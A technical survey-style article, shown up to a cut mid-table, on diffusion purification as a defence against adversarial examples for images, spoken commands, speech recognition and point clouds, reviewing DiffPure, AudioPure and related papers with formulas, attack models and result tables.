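# Diffusion purification for audio, speech and point-cloud models

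## What is diffusion purification, and what is different about sound and point clouds?

Diffusion purification defends trained machine-learning models against inputs that an attacker has altered. The defender adds random noise to each input, uses a diffusion model (a generative network that turns noise into realistic data) to remove the noise, and passes the result to the original model, which is unchanged. This is meant to remove the attacker's alteration along with the noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for images and called it DiffPure. Other researchers have since applied it to spoken commands, speech recognition, speaker verification and 3D shapes.

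### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer: a photograph of a dog, say, with every pixel nudged by an amount nobody would notice, which an image classifier then labels "frog". In the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give, $x'$ is an adversarial example for a natural input $x$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and

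$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the attack budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Two distances dominate the literature. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, and L2 is the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary L-infinity budget is 8/255, so each colour value may move by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

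Attackers usually find such changes with the model's own gradients, which measure how its error changes with each input value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, brings the result back within the budget, and repeats. Researchers report a defended model's clean accuracy, measured on unmodified inputs, and its robust accuracy, measured on attacked ones.

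The budget is a crude proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but they defend it by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

Adversarial training, the older defence, feeds adversarial examples to the model while it learns. It takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of attack the model trained on. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that Nie and colleagues report, a model trained against L-infinity attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, 19.2% under L2 attacks and 4.8% under an attack that warps the picture instead of changing its colours. One can use a purifier without retraining the classifier or assuming a particular attack, and DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same three tests. Later, stronger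 attacks have cut DiffPure's figures a good deal, but a defence that one can place in front of any existing model is still attractive.

### Adding the noise and taking it out

Diffusion models have two halves. The forward process mixes Gaussian noise into an input over many small steps, and a single formula gives the result of the first $t$ of them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

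Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is fresh random noise of the same shape, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that the designer fixes in advance. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from close to 1 towards 0, so $x_t$ goes from slightly noisy to almost pure noise. If step $s$ adds noise with a small variance $\beta_s$, and $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$, then $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha_s$ up to step $t$.

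The reverse process undoes this with a trained network $\epsilon_\theta$, which takes a noisy input and the step number and estimates the noise. Each reverse step subtracts a share of that estimate, rescales, and puts back a little new noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t,$$

where $\sigma_t$ sets how much new noise goes in and $z_t$ is another random draw. An image generator runs this from pure static all the way down. A purifier starts partway, from the noised input at a purification step $t^*$, so that enough of the original survives to determine what comes out.

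How well purification works depends mostly on $t^*$, which sets how much noise is added. Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, and too much also removes the content of the input. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best values were between 0.075 and 0.15 of the full schedule across three types of attack. Harder settings needed more noise, and they used 0.4 and 0.5 for a face-attribute task with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

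At $t^* = 0.1$ (100 of 1,000 steps), DiffPure kept 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 512 random test images. Its robust accuracy was 5.44 points above that of the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra training data. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and cannot handle colour corruptions. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed DiffPure at about four seconds per ImageNet image on a current data-centre GPU.

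### Why the noise should help, and what the proof leaves open

The published argument for the method concerns whole distributions of inputs. Call the distribution of clean images $p$ and that of adversarial images $q$, and run the forward process on both to get $p_t$ and $q_t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how well one can tell samples of one distribution from samples of another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Nie and colleagues proved that

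$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0,$$

with equality only when $p_t = q_t$. So the more noise, the harder it becomes to tell clean from adversarial. A lemma in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) gives the speed: the divergence falls at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}g(t)^2$ times the Fisher divergence, where $g(t)$ is the strength of the noise and the Fisher divergence compares the slopes of the two log-densities.

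*LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for the step-by-step version of the process. In the proof, the divergence at step $t$ equals the divergence at step $t+1$ plus a term that is never negative, so each step can only lose information about which distribution the input came from.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because almost any blurring satisfies it, and replacing every input with a blank page would bring the divergence to zero at once. The theorem also leaves open how much divergence remains at the $t^*$ that people use. If an image and its attacked copy differ by $\delta$, the divergence between their noised versions is $\bar\alpha_t\|\delta\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. With the usual linear schedule ($\beta$ rising from 0.1 to 20), $t^* = 0.1$ gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the model's pixel scale of −1 to 1, while the attacker changes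 each value by at most 0.06. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and the attacker may shift all of them, which together comes to about ten standard deviations of the noise. Someone who held both originals could tell the noised copies apart practically every time. So if the defence works at this setting, it is because the denoiser and the classifier respond weakly to what is left of the attack.

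The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a purified input keeps its class. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy distribution that has peaks at 1 and −1. After a point from the first peak is noised, the reverse process can carry it to the second, a mistake they call purification error. Purification can also change a classifier's label for a real image. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show a CIFAR-10 picture that the classifier correctly labels "dog" after purification at $t^* = 60$ but labels "frog" at $t^* = 100$, although the two purified pictures look alike. For another picture, 100 steps were too few to remove the attack. Because no single $t^*$ suits every input, they estimate how far each one lies from clean data and set the noise accordingly.

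There are results about single inputs, but they don't guarantee that purification helps. Nie and colleagues give an upper bound on the L2 distance between the purified and clean images, equal to the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with $t^*$. The bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, where it equals the size of the attack, so it can never show that purification brings an image closer to the original. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive a lower bound from the error that even a perfect denoiser would make, and this error also grows with $t^*$.

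*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images farther from the clean ones, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Purification did bring the attacked images as a set closer to the clean set, by a standard score for comparing image collections, but that score had no consistent relation to robustness across methods and noise levels.

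On their account, purification does compress. They took images scattered around a clean picture at a radius of about 1.0 and purified them all with the same random draws. The outputs landed in a cluster of radius 0.24. With fresh draws each time, the outputs spread over a radius of 3.28. Purification therefore shrinks the attacker's influence by a factor of about four, and its own randomness then moves the picture much farther than the attacker could. It is still unclear how much of the measured robustness comes from each effect, and the answer depends on what the attacker is assumed to know.

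### What the attacker may know

Papers on purification test against attackers with very different knowledge, and the labels are not consistent between them. Four cases matter.

- In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example against the bare model, and the experimenter then passes it through the purifier. Some papers call this "white-box" because the attacker had the classifier's weights.
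- In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the model at all, trains a substitute on similar data, attacks that, and reuses the result.
- In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the system and works from its answers. The answers may be probabilities or only the final label, and the number of queries is limited. This attacker needs no gradients.
- In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the whole defended system, purifier included, and designs the attack against it.

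The transfer and query-based cases follow the definitions in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Carlini and colleagues call the defence-unaware case "an absolute bare-minimum" and say that passing it in no way suggests a defence will survive further attacks. They apply the rule from cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the design. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as the random noise that the purifier draws afresh for each input.

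That randomness is the adaptive attacker's first problem. The gradient from one run of the purifier shows how to beat one particular draw of noise, and the next run will use another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard answer: run the defence many times on the same input, average the gradients, and step along the average. If $P_r$ is the purifier with random draw $r$ and $f$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, the method rests on the identity

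$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(P_r(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f(P_r(x))\big],$$

and a finite number of runs approximates the right-hand side. It makes a difference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attacked DiffPure with 20 PGD steps and found 69.04% robust accuracy with one run per step and 55.96% with ten.

Randomness is also one of the three causes of gradient obfuscation, a term Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A defence with obfuscated gradients can look strong merely because its gradients are hard to compute or follow, even though many adversarial examples still exist. The other two causes are operations with no usable gradient and very long chains of computation, which make gradients vanish or explode. Of nine defences that one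 leading conference accepted in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one in part. A diffusion purifier has two of the three causes by design, because it is random and runs its network many times in a row. The related work section of *DiffAttack* (2023) adds the problem of memory use, because plain backpropagation has to store every step.

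When gradients are missing or unreliable, attackers can fall back on backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the purifier normally but compute gradients as if it had returned its input unchanged. This takes little compute and suits a purifier that changes its input only slightly.

Warning signs of gradient obfuscation include query-based attacks doing better than gradient-based ones and an attack with an unlimited budget failing to break the model. Authors often use a checklist of such signs as evidence that their own defence does not rely on obfuscation, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist misses some cases and is not a conclusive test.

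DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, always measured at the 8/255 budget, depends heavily on the attack. Nie and colleagues measured 81.40% under BPDA with EOT and 70.64% under AutoAttack with EOT. Later evaluations, summarised by Liu and Wei, used PGD with EOT and full gradients and found 46.84% and 45.83%. Part of the gap comes from errors in computing gradients through the purifier. When Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker the random draws, robust accuracy fell to 16.8%. This last attack is mostly useful for diagnosis, though it would be realistic if the random seed leaked. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness explains more of the robustness than the shrinking gap between distributions does, and that it explains most of it. This is consistent with an earlier result from Nie and colleagues, who replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one and saw robust accuracy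 under AutoAttack drop from 70.64% to 39.86%. Liu and Wei add that averaging over runs does not fully overcome the randomness, because the average direction is still not the best one for the attacker. Either way, a robust accuracy measured for a random purifier is an upper limit that a later attack may lower.

### What images have that sound and point clouds lack

Image purifiers assume that every picture has the same height and width, that each position in the grid has fixed neighbours, and that the attacker can change the values in the grid but not their number. Class labels also stay correct through many changes in detail, so the reverse process can redraw fur or grass quite freely as long as the picture still shows a dog.

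A sound recording is a long list of air-pressure readings with no fixed size, because its length depends on how long someone spoke. A system can work on this raw waveform or convert it to a Mel spectrogram by cutting it into short windows, measuring the energy at each frequency in each window, and rescaling the frequencies to match human hearing. The spectrogram looks like a picture, so the obvious approach is to run an image purifier on it.

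In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduce AudioPure, a purifier for spoken commands, and identify two problems with that plan. DiffPure's diffusion model accepts inputs of only one width and height, and even on clips of equal length, a spectrogram purifier was less robust than one that works on the waveform. They suspect this is because a spectrogram carries less information. The limit on the size of an attack also usually applies to the waveform, and where a recording is nearly silent, a tiny change to the waveform can be a large change in a spectrogram with a logarithmic scale.

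The purifier also has to preserve different things for different tasks. For a spoken command, it has to preserve one word from a short list. For automatic speech recognition (ASR), it has to preserve every word of a sentence, and one slurred syllable can make the transcript wrong. Automatic speaker verification (ASV), which checks whether a given person is speaking, depends on fine details of the voice that a denoiser could smooth over while leaving every word intelligible.

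Point clouds are even less like images. A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates, from a laser scanner or a computer model of an object, so a purifier or classifier has to give the same answer whatever order the points are listed in. PointNet, an early and influential design, does this by pooling over all the points. Point clouds also lack colour and texture, so a denoiser has less information to use. *PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022), which applies diffusion purification to 3D shapes, therefore uses a diffusion model that is also guided by a summary of the whole shape.

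Attackers can also add or delete points as well as shift them, so the attack budget may be a number of points instead of a distance. The forward process adds Gaussian noise to the coordinates, which moves every point but doesn't create or remove any, so it is a more obvious defence against shifted points than against missing ones. Choosing a distance is also difficult. Chamfer distance, a popular way to compare two clouds, violates the triangle inequality, which is partly why Sun and colleagues used only L2 and L-infinity. Many point-cloud classifiers also find each point's nearest neighbours, a step that obstructs gradients, so gradient obfuscation can be present before anyone adds a purifier.

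### Metrics and test sets

Clean and robust accuracy are enough for spoken commands and 3D shapes, where each input has one right label. Speech recognition is instead measured by the character error rate (CER), the number of wrong, missing and extra characters in a transcript divided by the length of the correct one. Speaker verification is measured by the equal error rate (EER). A verifier accepts a voice when its similarity score passes a threshold, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

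The test sets that come up most often are these:

- Speech Commands is a collection of about 100,000 short recordings of single words. SC09 is the part of it that holds the digits zero to nine.
- Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and it serves for speech recognition.
- VoxCeleb consists of speech by thousands of well-known people, cut from online interview videos, and it serves for speaker verification.
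- ModelNet40 has 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, of which 2,468 are for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each.

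## How was image purification adapted to short spoken commands?

AudioPure adapts DiffPure by replacing its image generator with a sound generator and correcting the arithmetic in two places. Without these corrections, the cleaned recordings stay noisy. Wu's co-authors Weili Nie and Chaowei Xiao had also worked on DiffPure, and Wei Ping had helped build the sound generator. The team tested the defence on spoken commands, one of the easiest speech tasks.

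### From waveform to word

In *DiffWave*, Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020) describe a diffusion model that generates raw waveforms. AudioPure uses the version they trained on SC09, a dataset of spoken digits. The training set has 31,158 clips by 2,032 speakers, about 8.7 hours of audio. Each clip lasts one second and is sampled 16,000 times per second, so the model receives it as a list of 16,000 numbers between −1 and 1.

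The network is a stack of 36 convolution layers. Each layer combines three readings, and the gap between them doubles with each layer, up to 2,048, before the pattern repeats. By Kong and colleagues' formula, each output value depends on about a second and a half of sound. Because convolutions slide along the signal, the network can process clips of any length, unlike DiffPure's image model, which needs a fixed input size.

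Purification depends on a good model of clean data, and DiffWave models spoken digits well. Listeners rated its generated digits 3.39 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.72 for real recordings and 2.03 for the best older generator in the comparison. Kong and colleagues had also tried it as a denoiser. They mixed noises such as a running tap and an exercise bike into test clips and fed the result into the reverse process at step 25 of 200, without first adding Gaussian noise. They published listening samples from this test but no scores. They also noticed that the most effective denoising happens in the last few steps, near the clean signal, which are the only steps AudioPure runs.

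The whole system works like this:

1. It takes the incoming waveform, attacked or not, and runs the forward process for $n^*$ steps. The default is 3 of DiffWave's 200.
2. It runs the same number of reverse steps with DiffWave, which gives a cleaned waveform.
3. It converts that waveform to a Mel spectrogram.
4. An ordinary image-style classifier (a ResNeXt network in the main experiments) reads the spectrogram and picks the word.

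As a formula, with $F$ for the classifier,

$$\text{prediction} = F\big(\text{Mel}(\text{Purifier}(x, n^*))\big).$$

The attacker changes $x$ at the start of this chain. Wu and colleagues attack the entire chain, using the adjoint method to compute gradients, which recomputes the reverse process instead of storing every step.

### Two corrections to the image recipe

DiffPure treats diffusion as a continuous-time process and solves it with a general equation solver. Wu and colleagues kept the continuous-time form, but when they converted DiffWave to it using DiffPure's method, the purified clips were still noisy and the classifier did worse on them. They found two causes.

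One is the amount of fresh noise that each reverse step puts back. There are two standard choices for its variance, $\beta_n$ itself or the smaller

$$\tilde\beta_n = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_{n-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\beta_n .$$

Diffusion models can use either of two standard variances for the noise they add at each denoising step. The choice hardly matters for images, and DiffPure uses the larger variance. DiffWave uses the smaller one, and its output became noisy when Wu and colleagues switched it to the larger. AudioPure therefore keeps the smaller variance.

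Audio is plausibly more sensitive to this choice because AudioPure runs only three steps, and the two settings differ substantially at two of them. DiffWave's $\beta_n$ rises linearly from 0.0001 at step 1 to 0.02 at step 200, so $\beta_n = 0.0001\,n$. At step 3 the larger setting adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0173, compared with 0.0122 for the smaller. At step 2 the values are 0.0141 and 0.0082, and at step 1 they are equal by definition. The fraction in the formula approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so in an image purifier that runs 100 steps the two settings nearly agree for most of the run.

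The other cause is the noise schedule. DiffPure replaces the list of $\beta_n$ values with a smooth line and computes $\bar\alpha$ from an integral under it. This is a good approximation with 1,000 steps but a poor one with 200, especially near the start. With the usual conversion of DiffWave's schedule, the integral gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.0273 after three steps, compared with 0.0245 from the discrete list. The noise power is therefore about a quarter higher than the network was trained on at that step. In DiffPure's own setting, 100 steps of 1,000, the mismatch in power is under 1%. Wu and colleagues fixed the mismatch by taking $\beta$ and $\bar\alpha$ directly from the discrete list.

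The paper describes the effect of both problems in words but doesn't report accuracy with each correction switched off, so one can't tell which matters more. Both corrections are probably worth making when moving DiffPure to a diffusion model with few steps.

### How much noise, and how large an attack

Three steps of DiffWave's schedule add very little noise:

$$1-\bar\alpha_3 = 1 - 0.9999 \times 0.9998 \times 0.9997 \approx 0.0006, \qquad \sqrt{0.0006} \approx 0.0245 .$$

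The main experiments use an L-infinity budget of 0.002, so the noise on a typical reading is about twelve times the largest change the attacker can make to it. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the ratio is about five.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the noise swamps the attack, because the attacker may move all 16,000 readings. A change of 0.002 to each has an L2 size of

$$0.002 \times \sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 0.253,$$

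and 0.253 is the L2 budget that Wu and colleagues chose. Divided by 0.0245, it comes to a little over ten standard deviations of the noise, almost the same as for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. As with those images, the noise alone therefore doesn't hide the attack.

Because the budgets match, every change that the L-infinity limit allows also fits inside the L2 limit, but not the other way round. For instance, an L2 attacker could concentrate the whole budget on a hundredth of a second and move those 160 readings by 0.02 each, ten times the L-infinity limit. A perfect attacker should therefore do at least as well under L2 as under L-infinity, against any defence.

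### Results on spoken digits

The table gives accuracy in per cent on SC09. The white-box columns show accuracy under 100-step PGD against the whole defended system. FAKEBOB is a query-based attack that estimates gradients from how the system's scores change when the input sound changes slightly.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 100 steps | L2, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
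| Five simple filters | 99–100 | 1 | 0 | 16–24 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure, $n^*=3$ | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

The simple filters (two kinds of smoothing, downsampling, a low-pass and a band-pass filter) fail against an attacker who knows about them. Adversarial training is the main competitor to AudioPure. Wu and colleagues trained that model on ten-step L-infinity attacks with the same 0.002 budget, and it reaches 86% accuracy against a ten-step L-infinity attack, compared with 89% for AudioPure. The gap grows as the attacker takes more steps, and it is largest under L2 attacks, which its training did not include. AudioPure's accuracy stopped falling at around 70 steps in runs of up to 150.

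According to the abstract, AudioPure also beats existing methods under black-box attacks, but adversarial training did better by six points against one of them, FAKEBOB.

Wu and colleagues don't state how many clips they attacked, so it is hard to judge how reliable these numbers are. They count 4,890 test utterances, but that is the whole Speech Commands test split, and the digits are only part of it. Several details suggest the real number is much smaller. Every accuracy is a whole per cent. The undefended classifier scores exactly 100% on clean clips, whereas a ResNeXt that Kong and colleagues trained on the same digits scored 98.76% on the test set. Wu and colleagues also used 100 clips for their timing runs and 100 as the test set for another keyword task. If they used 100 here too, an accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The six-point loss to adversarial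 training under FAKEBOB could then be chance, the 13-point lead under L-infinity would be some evidence of a real advantage, and the 19-point lead under L2 would be unlikely to be chance.

I would trust the L2 figure least because accuracy was the same under both norms. Either the L2 attacker's extra freedom did not help, or the attack failed to use it.

A re-run by other people supports this. *Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, an undated student project page that presents a rival defence, reports that AudioPure's accuracy was 63% under 100-step L-infinity PGD and 29% under L2, averaged over five runs on 100 spoken-digit clips, with 95% clean accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the page doesn't give the attack budgets and people who propose a new defence have little reason to tune the old one. Still, the L2 figure is well below the L-infinity one, as expected from the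 geometry, and the drop from the original 84% under L2 to 29% is large enough that the original result needs a careful replication.

Wu and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They trained a substitute classifier on the defended system's output scores, attacked the substitute, and tested the resulting examples on both the undefended classifier and the defended system. With AudioPure at five steps, the examples cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 58% and left the defended system's at 94%. At one step, the figures were 22% and 99%.

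The purifier works in front of other classifiers without retraining. With it, four spectrogram classifiers of different designs kept between 79% and 85% accuracy under a 70-step L-infinity attack. A fifth, which takes the raw waveform as input, kept 70%, compared with 12% without the purifier.

Other ways of cleaning the input did much worse. A speech denoiser that Wu and colleagues trained on attacked clips had 1% accuracy under the 70-step attack, and 41% after further training against attacks on the whole system. A defence that rebuilds each clip with a generative adversarial network (an older type of generator) classified only 8% of clean clips correctly. So a strong generator matters, though the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the randomness in the diffusion process, which the denoiser lacks.

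With three steps, the purifier increased the time to process a one-second clip from about 0.1 seconds to 1.0 seconds on a high-end consumer graphics card.

### Choosing the purification step

Wu and colleagues varied both the attack budget and the number of diffusion steps, using a ten-step L-infinity attack. The second row of the table below gives the standard deviation of the added noise, which follows from DiffWave's schedule, and the rest is robust accuracy in per cent.

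| | $n^*=0$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0173 | 0.0245 | 0.0387 | 0.0529 | 0.0741 |
| Budget 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
| Budget 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
| Budget 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Budget 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 57 | 63 |

Larger attacks need more noise, as with images, but the best noise level grows more slowly than the attack budget. It is five times the budget in the top row and about two and a half times in the bottom row.

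At ten steps, accuracy is almost the same in all four rows, between 63% and 68%, although the budget differs by a factor of eight, so the attack is unlikely to be limiting accuracy there. More likely, the purifier itself turns some digits into others, a purification error that also occurs with images.

The default of three steps is a compromise. At the attack budget used in the main results, a single step scored 94%, against 89% for three, and took roughly half the time. But the defender can't control the attacker's budget, and the single-step score falls quickly above that level, to 27% at 0.008. The speaker-verification tests in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) still run AudioPure's published model at one step by default, to degrade the voice less.

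With five steps, AudioPure still classified 67% of clips correctly at a budget of 0.02, 42% at 0.03, and none at 0.05. At 0.03, the distortion is obvious in a plot of the waveform. The drop to zero is reassuring in one respect, because accuracy that stayed high however large the budget would be a sign of gradient obfuscation.

### Purifying the waveform or the spectrogram

For comparison, Wu and colleagues built a second purifier, DiffSpec, which runs after the audio is converted to a spectrogram instead of before. It is an image diffusion model that they trained from scratch on Mel spectrograms of the SC09 clips, again with 200 steps.

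| Purifier | Clean | L-infinity, 10 steps | L-infinity, 100 steps | L2, 10 steps | L2, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffWave (waveform) | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| DiffSpec (spectrogram) | 99 | 92 | 71 | 74 | 49 |

DiffSpec does better than DiffWave on clean clips and against the weakest L-infinity attack, so the paper's claim that DiffWave "consistently outperforms" it is slightly too strong. DiffWave does clearly better against stronger attacks, and it leads by 35 points under L2.

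Wu and colleagues blame the information lost in the spectrogram, which may be part of the explanation. But the classifier receives only the spectrogram in both cases, so the missing information can help only the purifier. The purifiers also differ in size and training. DiffWave is a large published model that Kong and colleagues trained for a million steps, while DiffSpec is a small model that works on 32-by-32 images and was trained for 80,000. And because the attack budget applies to the waveform, noise that is much larger than the attack there may not be much larger in the spectrogram. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

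Later work suggests that purifying the spectrogram can be effective. In *DualPure*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) first disturb the waveform to break up the attack, then run a diffusion model on the frequency features. They report gains of about 6.3 points under white-box attacks and 1.1 under black-box ones. In the student re-run, DualPure kept 74% under the 100-step L-infinity attack and 41% under L2, each about 11 or 12 points more than AudioPure. It took 0.07 seconds per clip, compared with 0.5 for AudioPure.

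### Longer keywords, and a purifier trained on attacks

Because SC09 clips all have the same length, Wu and colleagues used Qualcomm's keyword collection to test whether a waveform purifier handles variable lengths. The collection has 4,270 recordings of four keywords, lasting 0.48 to 1.92 seconds. They trained a recurrent classifier, which accepts any length, and continued training DiffWave on the new recordings for 50,000 steps.

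On the 100 test clips, the undefended classifier scored 100% on clean inputs and 0% under a ten-step L-infinity attack at 0.002. With AudioPure at two steps, it scored 91% and 61%. The method therefore runs on clips of variable length, but clean accuracy drops by nine points instead of three, and 61% is far below the 90% reached on digits with the same attack and the same two steps. One possible reason is that the small training set of 3,770 clips produced a weaker model of clean speech. AudioPure does not require retraining the classifier, but the purifier must be trained on the kind of sound it cleans.

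Wu and colleagues also trained DiffWave further on altered speech, but this made little difference to accuracy. They altered each clip within the 0.002 budget to change its spectrogram as much as possible, which requires neither a label nor a classifier. They then trained the model so that its purified output matched the original clip in both waveform and spectrogram. Clean accuracy stayed at 97% and accuracy under the ten-step attack stayed at 89%, while accuracy under the 70-step attack went from 84% to 82%. They take this as support for using the pretrained model as it is. However, they tested only one training method at one setting, and the alterations were not aimed at the classifier, so a more direct kind of training might still help.

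### What the certificates cover

All the figures so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of result, a guarantee against every possible change up to a certain L2 size. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets at least a share $p > 1/2$ of the votes, then no change smaller than

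$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. $R$ is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a class needs about 69% of the votes for a radius of 0.25 and 99.9% for a radius of 1.5. One can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. Wu and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies.

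An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy sound, and this is where DiffWave comes in. For a given $\sigma$ one looks up the diffusion step $n$ with the same amount of noise, rescales the input, and removes the noise in a single jump:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}}\Big(x_n - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)\Big).$$

Running every reverse step for 100,000 copies of each clip would cost far too much, so the method uses the network once per copy.

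Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of clips that the system classifies correctly with a certificate at least that large. In per cent, at $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Classifier under smoothing | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on noisy clips | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| Ordinary, with DiffWave in front | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |

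At small radii, DiffWave is about as accurate as a classifier trained specially for noise, and at large radii it is more accurate, without any retraining. At $\sigma = 1.0$ it is more accurate at every radius, but its accuracy is only 27% at radius 0 and 22% at 0.25.

The 0.25 column is most comparable to the attack results because 0.25 is nearly equal to the L2 budget of 0.253. The guarantee at 0.25 also covers L-infinity changes of up to 0.00198 per reading. It holds for 40% of clips, while the PGD attacks failed on 84%.

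These two figures belong to different systems. The noise used for certification is many times larger than the standard defence's 0.0245. It corresponds to roughly step 66 of DiffWave's schedule, or step 89 if $\sigma$ is a variance, as a formula in the paper's appendix implies. At that noise level, the system classifies fewer than half of the clips correctly even without an attack. The certificate therefore doesn't apply to AudioPure with three steps, whose 84% comes only from tests against attacks.

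## Can it recover whole sentences for speech recognition?

A purifier can usually stop a speech recogniser from transcribing the sentence an attacker planted. Recovering what the speaker said is harder, and in most published tests purification does so only partly. The two goals are nearly the same for spoken digits, because a clip that no longer fools the classifier normally gets its correct label back, but the transcript of a sentence can be useless even when the attack fails completely.

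### Stopping the planted sentence

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured both goals on the same recordings. They took 900 English sentences from Common Voice, 300 each of about 1–2, 3–4 and 6–7 seconds, and assigned each group one target transcription. The targets were "open all doors" for the short sentences, "switch off internet connection" for the medium ones, and a request for a table for sixteen at a seafood restaurant for the long ones.

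They used an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. It searches for the change $\delta$ to a recording $x$ that solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\, t),$$

where $t$ is the target sentence, $\ell$ is low when the recogniser's output matches $t$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. A separate limit caps how loud $\delta$ may be relative to the speech, and the attack keeps tightening that limit until it finds no further solution. The finished recording therefore only just produces the target, so one would expect a small disturbance to break it.

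Kühne and colleagues put AudioPure's waveform purifier, run for one to five steps, in front of Deep Speech, an older open-source speech recogniser from Mozilla. They computed the attacks against Deep Speech alone. Each cell in the table gives results for short, medium and long sentences, in that order. The transcript scores are 100 minus the character error rate in per cent.

| Steps | Attack success, % | Score on clean speech | Score on attacked speech |
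|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 / 91 / 94 | 78 / 86 / 86 | 19 / 21 / 25 |
| 1 | 1.3 / 0.3 / 0.03 | 72 / 76 / 74 | 43 / 35 / 36 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 67 / 65 | 46 / 40 / 40 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 59 / 61 / 58 | 48 / 44 / 44 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 55 / 56 / 52 | 48 / 46 / 45 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 51 / 47 | 46 / 46 / 44 |

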